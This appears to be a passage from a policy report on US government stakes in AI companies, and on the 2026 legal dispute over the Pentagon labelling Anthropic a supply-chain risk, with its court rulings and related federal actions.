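The two proposals would give the government very different amounts of control. A donated 5 percent stake without special rights would leave OpenAI's management in charge. With half the shares and seats on the board, the government could block almost any major decision and would probably get its way on most. Sanders wants to share out the wealth rather than direct research, but a later administration could use the votes for either purpose.

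Trump's advisers also disagreed about what to do with any shares. Newsquawk's *US admin officials weighed how to structure government stakes*, citing Semafor, says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

Anthropic reportedly took no part in the June talks (Thubron 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*), and both the company and the administration later denied discussing a stake. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has suggested its own public fund. Anthropic seems willing to consider sharing AI's profits with the public, but nothing indicates that it has offered the government shares.

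Trump returned to the subject in an interview with TIME on 28 September, reported in The Next Web's *Trump tells TIME the US might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He ruled out nationalising the laboratories. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had in Intel, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." The interviewers had suggested the idea, so his answer is weak evidence of a plan.

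In *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, Stan (2026) pointed out in June that no legal mechanism existed for the government to take stakes in AI laboratories. Intel had unpaid grants to exchange for shares, but the laboratories have no comparable grants. The government would need donations, money from Congress to buy shares, or a tax like the one Sanders proposed.

### Nvidia, and what has been agreed

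Nvidia has no such grants either. In August 2025 Bessent ruled out a stake, saying Nvidia didn't need financial support (Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*). In late November 2026 Trump told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" to take one. On 1 December Semafor reported that he had raised the idea privately with officials but not with Nvidia (The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*). No size, structure or date has emerged. Nvidia is the world's second most valuable company, so 10 percent of it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

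The administration already has influence at Nvidia, though it owns no shares in the company. Nvidia's board removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November over alleged misconduct, then reinstated him less than two weeks later. The company said senior US officials had helped convince the board that he was not a security risk, and Trump said he had persuaded the directors himself.

| Proposal or deal | Position in early December 2026 |
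|---|---|
| 9.9 percent of Intel | Agreed, with most shares issued; a lawsuit is pending |
| Share of Nvidia's and AMD's China sales | Agreed at 15 percent in 2025; current rate unclear |
| 5 percent of OpenAI and its rivals | Talks with OpenAI, but no announced terms |
| Stake in Anthropic | Trump "might"; both sides have denied talks |
| Sanders' 50 percent tax | A proposal |
| Stake in Nvidia | An idea that Trump has discussed privately |

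### How large is the portfolio?

Published counts of the government's other holdings vary widely. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counts 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in late October counted 43 deals, and a June report in the Miami Herald mentioned nearly a dozen investments.

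The totals differ partly because they include different things. Cato's list includes a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives the government a veto over some decisions, and a deal with Lithium Americas for warrants. The Journal counts announced deals, including ones that haven't closed. Most of the government's investments in nine quantum computing companies, including $1 billion for IBM, had yet to close.

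Estimates of the money range from $10 billion to $30 billion. The lower one, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, dates from February 2026, and most of it is the Intel stake. The higher one, from the Council on Foreign Relations, appeared in October, after more deals. Many deals also combine shares with loans and supply agreements, so analysts' choices about what to include may explain some of the gap. Taking the higher figure over the 21 months from January 2025:

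- $30 billion ÷ 21 × 12 ≈ $17 billion a year, about 13 percent of the American yardstick.

Much of that money isn't for AI. At least 16 of the Journal's 43 deals involve metals, minerals and other natural resources. Another 14 are in semiconductors, though the Journal seems to include two fusion energy companies in that category. One of the semiconductor deals gives $150 million to xLight, which makes lasers for chipmaking and is a small American counterpart to the work on light sources in China. None of the deals the Journal describes pays for developing an AI model.

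The administration also favours companies without buying shares. In November the Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick would soon name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*, citing that report, says the chosen companies could get faster export licences, help abroad and access to federal finance. The label is part of a Commerce Department programme, launched in October 2025, for exporting packages of American chips, models and software (MeriTalk's *Commerce Launches AI Export Drive to Globalize US Tech Stack*). Many of the companies compete directly with each other, so naming them all does not amount to choosing one to build AGI.

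### Compared with Chinese state shareholding

The Wire China contrasts the American debate with China's "systematic approach" to investing in companies. The two governments' purposes overlap most in chips, where Washington bought into Intel and Beijing's chip fund bought into SMIC so that each country could make its own chips. But Chinese guidance funds exist mainly to build up industries, while American officials more often defend their stakes by pointing to the profit.

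The US government's stake in Intel gives it less say in company decisions than the Chinese state gets from some much smaller stakes. Washington has promised to vote with Intel's board, whereas the Chinese state's 1 percent stake in a ByteDance subsidiary came with a board seat. The US government's golden share in U.S. Steel is closer to the Chinese practice.

The American portfolio is much less planned than China's. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told the Journal that Washington has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". Chinese funds have conflicting goals, but they do have managers and stated purposes.

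China's funds also have a firmer legal basis. China's 2014 budget reform left local governments free to buy shares, whereas Congress has passed no law setting up the US government's share portfolio, though it did authorise the best-known earlier example, the bank rescues of 2008. However, an Intel shareholder can take the US government to court and get board minutes published, while Manus and Meta had no right of appeal when Beijing undid their deal.

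### Public return or a conflict of interest?

Defenders of the stakes, including Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, argue that taxpayers who support a company should share in its success (The Washington Times, 2025). Intel's case supports this argument so far. Counting all the shares, the government has a paper gain of about $18 billion, while an ordinary grant would have given it no share of the rise in Intel's stock. Some of that gain came at the expense of other shareholders, because the new shares diluted theirs.

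The second defence is security of supply. Intel says it is the only company that both develops and makes leading-edge processors in the United States, which would matter if the country lost access to TSMC's factories in Taiwan. In 2025 the rating agency Fitch judged that the deal would improve Intel's cash position but not the weak demand for its chips. Demand has since improved, and Intel's data centre and AI revenue has risen 78 percent in a year. It's hard to say how much the stake contributed. Intel's next Arizona factory isn't due until 2028.

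Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with a stake in one of the teams. It regulates these companies and buys from them, so it could favour those it holds shares in over their competitors. Scott Lincicome, also of Cato, worries that boards will put the government's wishes ahead of their companies' interests. Gary Hufbauer of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says that governments rarely abandon a failing company once they have invested in it.

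These objections are more serious for the laboratories than for Intel. If the government held 5 percent of OpenAI, a safety rule that cut the company's value by a fifth would cost the public fund $8.5 billion. Households expecting a dividend might oppose the rule too. The Decoder suggests OpenAI could use a stake to protect itself from regulation, and that the government would have more reason to rescue it if its bets failed. OpenAI has already asked the White House for loans and loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity, though Altman has said the government shouldn't bail companies out. Security of supply is a weak argument for these stakes, because the leading laboratories have raised enormous sums privately.

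The Intel deal partly shows two of the six features, state funding and state ownership, but the sum is small and the government has promised not to run the company. If OpenAI donated a stake to the government, that would add a little more state ownership but no state funding.

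## Anthropic, the Pentagon and federal control over AI laboratories

The US government is both a large customer and a regulator of frontier laboratories, so it can pressure them without owning shares in them. In 2026 it tried to exclude Anthropic from military work after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes. Anthropic sued, winning one case and losing another.

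### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic was the first frontier laboratory to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which no person decides whether a weapon attacks. The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin sets out the uncontested facts.

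In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, concerning autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI.

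Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers and would never let a supplier hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

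### What the label does

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave heavy users such as the Pentagon six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The Pentagon put its justification in writing afterwards. In a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the formal decision the next day. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

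The formal label is much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. A missile maker, for example, would have to stop using Claude on the missile but could keep using it for unrelated business. The Pentagon's chief information officer allowed 180 days for the removal, a period that would have ended around the start of September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department was still moving classified work to other models in September and expected to finish by October.

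Trump's order hurt Anthropic's business well beyond the military. The Treasury and the State Department cut ties with the company within days, and the nuclear weapons agency that takes part in the Genesis Mission told its teams to pause work involving Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about dealing with it. The company estimated that the measures together would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its 2026 sales.

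### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
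| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government in August. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public, and that they had given it no chance to respond before they acted. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business with the company. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Her ruling doesn't oblige the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

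The technical evidence weakened the government's case. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government didn't rebut this. To change Claude, Anthropic must supply a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before use. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

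The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it declined to suspend the second label while the case continued, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military technology during a war, according to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

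In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon's supply chain risk label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority counted training Claude to refuse some tasks as manipulating the product, though it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a repost of an ABC News report.

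The different definitions explain much of the split, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law. But the majority rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims, while Lin accepted such claims about much the same events.

The Pentagon could probably label any leading laboratory under the majority's reading of "manipulate", because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic says in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

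Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for that rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

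For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", which doesn't rule out other uses.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Pentagon's supporters make a reasonable argument about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a fellow there, says a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI).

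This is a good argument for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, which Anthropic never contested and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with. It's a much weaker argument for telling the whole government to stop using Claude, or for forbidding a defence contractor to use it in civilian work.

OpenAI's contracts make the Pentagon's position harder to understand. In July OpenAI said its agreements with the department ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These are close to the limits that led Hegseth to blacklist Anthropic, though the actual terms may be looser. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater". If the terms are similar to Anthropic's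 limits, Lin's explanation that the government was punishing Anthropic for arguing in public becomes more convincing.

Michael has since told the business channel CNBC that Anthropic wouldn't allow battlefield management or weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions go well beyond the two limits in Lin's account, so either Anthropic's terms have changed or Michael described them loosely.

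### Holding back finished models

The government has also intervened in the release of new models. On 2 June Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that set up voluntary testing by the National Security Agency. Developers can offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before release.

That month the administration also ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from its two best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic believed officials had acted because researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. It objected that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, according to Mint's *US grows anxious over AI, orders Sam Altman to delay GPT 5.6*.

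On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It gave the model to about 20 partners first and shared their details with the authorities. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (The Information, cited in McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). Publicly, he supported extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*).

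OpenAI expected a wider release within weeks, and by early September it was rolling out a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. The government had therefore only briefly affected who could use a finished product. Even so, a private company had let officials vet its customers under an unfinished framework that was supposed to be voluntary.

### The accord and the "Super Intelligence Force"

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Anthropic signed four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, while it was blacklisted at the Pentagon.

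Outside auditors could make it harder for a laboratory to hide a dangerous model or a security lapse. They would not judge whether the laboratory should be building AGI, and the accord doesn't call for the signatories to share chips or results.

Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The force's 120-day deadline falls in early 2027, so it is too soon to judge it by results. Like the Manhattan Project under General Groves, it has a single chief, but Groves had a budget, land and contracts. Clayton would need money from Congress to pay for a model, and a law giving him the power to order a private laboratory to build one.

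### The Defense Production Act

The law most likely to be used for such an order is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. It lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers'. The act is also the legal basis for the DX priority rating that the US-China commission wanted for AI equipment.

The Biden administration's reporting rule for very large training runs, since revoked, relied on the act. In February, Hegseth went much further and threatened to use it to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on his terms. He chose the supply-chain label instead, and no account of the dispute reports that he later used the act on Anthropic or any other laboratory.

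It isn't clear that the threat would have worked. The act is well suited to making a factory that already produces what the government needs serve the government before other customers. Anthropic's two limits were contract terms, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them, so a court might have seen the Pentagon's demand as an order for an existing product on new terms. But the D.C. Circuit stressed the refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude. To remove them, the Pentagon would have had to order a differently trained model, and a company could argue that the act doesn't require it to make a product it has chosen not to make. If such an order succeeded, it would be the first real case of the federal government telling an AI laboratory what to build.

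### Refusing, suing and staying in business

Anthropic refused a direct demand from the defence secretary, and its chief executive publicly explained why the same week. The company then sued, an option Manus and Meta did not have when Beijing undid their deal. The government had to hand over internal memoranda and emails that undermined its case. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, filed a brief supporting the company in their personal capacities, as did 149 former judges.

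The company also prospered. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February, two weeks before Trump's order. On 19 November it listed its shares on the Nasdaq at a value of almost $2 trillion, after raising about $81.3 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Lin's injunction helped, since it suspended the government-wide ban in months when frightened customers might have left.

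A Chinese founder who publicly refused a military demand would have no comparable court to turn to. Chinese companies can bargain quietly, delay or move abroad, as Manus did. It is hard to imagine one winning a court ruling that the defence minister had punished it for its opinions, then selling shares to the public three months later.

### Pressure that courts don't reach

Anthropic's experience may not be typical of American companies. It had rich investors, a product that government agencies badly wanted, and enough other customers to survive losing one. A small company that earned most of its revenue from the Pentagon could go bankrupt while waiting for a court to rule in its favor.

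The lawsuits also did little to reduce the fear that the label created. One of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the US drug regulator. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. OpenAI's staff reportedly worried that the government's actions against Anthropic could affect their own launches, which helps explain why OpenAI accepted a request it disliked. Courts have no order to set aside when a company does what officials want before they issue one.

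Seventeen former national security officials, including Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan, argued in a brief of 20 October supporting a rehearing that the ruling lets any administration use its buying power to "punish any company that falls out of favor". They also expect laboratories to adopt fewer safeguards if each one might bring a blacklisting, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Laboratories might instead adopt more safeguards, since Anthropic's refusal doesn't seem to have hurt it with investors, but few executives would choose to risk a blacklisting.

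The laboratories need more from the federal government than contracts. In November, Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Federal decisions on permits, tariffs and chips can raise or lower those costs. OpenAI has asked for federal loans and discussed giving the government shares. These companies have good reason to stay friendly with an administration, regardless of their legal rights.

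### Limits on use, or orders to build?

Nearly everything the federal government did to the AI laboratories in 2026 concerned existing models. Officials argued about who could use them, when the public would get them and what the military could do with them. Neither the courts nor the press has described a federal order to pursue AGI, combine two laboratories' research or move chips from one laboratory to another.

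Procurement has a weaker influence on what companies develop. The Pentagon has begun to use frontier models tuned for military work, and its "any lawful use" clause gives suppliers a reason to train versions that refuse less. The Pentagon exerts this influence as a large customer, and the effect is greater on military versions of models than on the research behind them.

AI companies still seem to choose the pace of their own research, which a government running a race to AGI would be unlikely to allow. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had deliberately slowed its work on new models. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru AI* (Dima, 2026), citing AFP, reports that until at least January each new model will get six more weeks of work on its values and safeguards before large-scale training, and that the company has moved more than 100 employees to security,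 compliance and safeguards. Amodei made this decision while estimating that Anthropic was only six to 12 months ahead of its main Chinese competitors.

Neither the Anthropic dispute nor the government's other interventions show any of the six features. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act came closest to a single command, but he made it to get access to a finished model, and he didn't carry it out.
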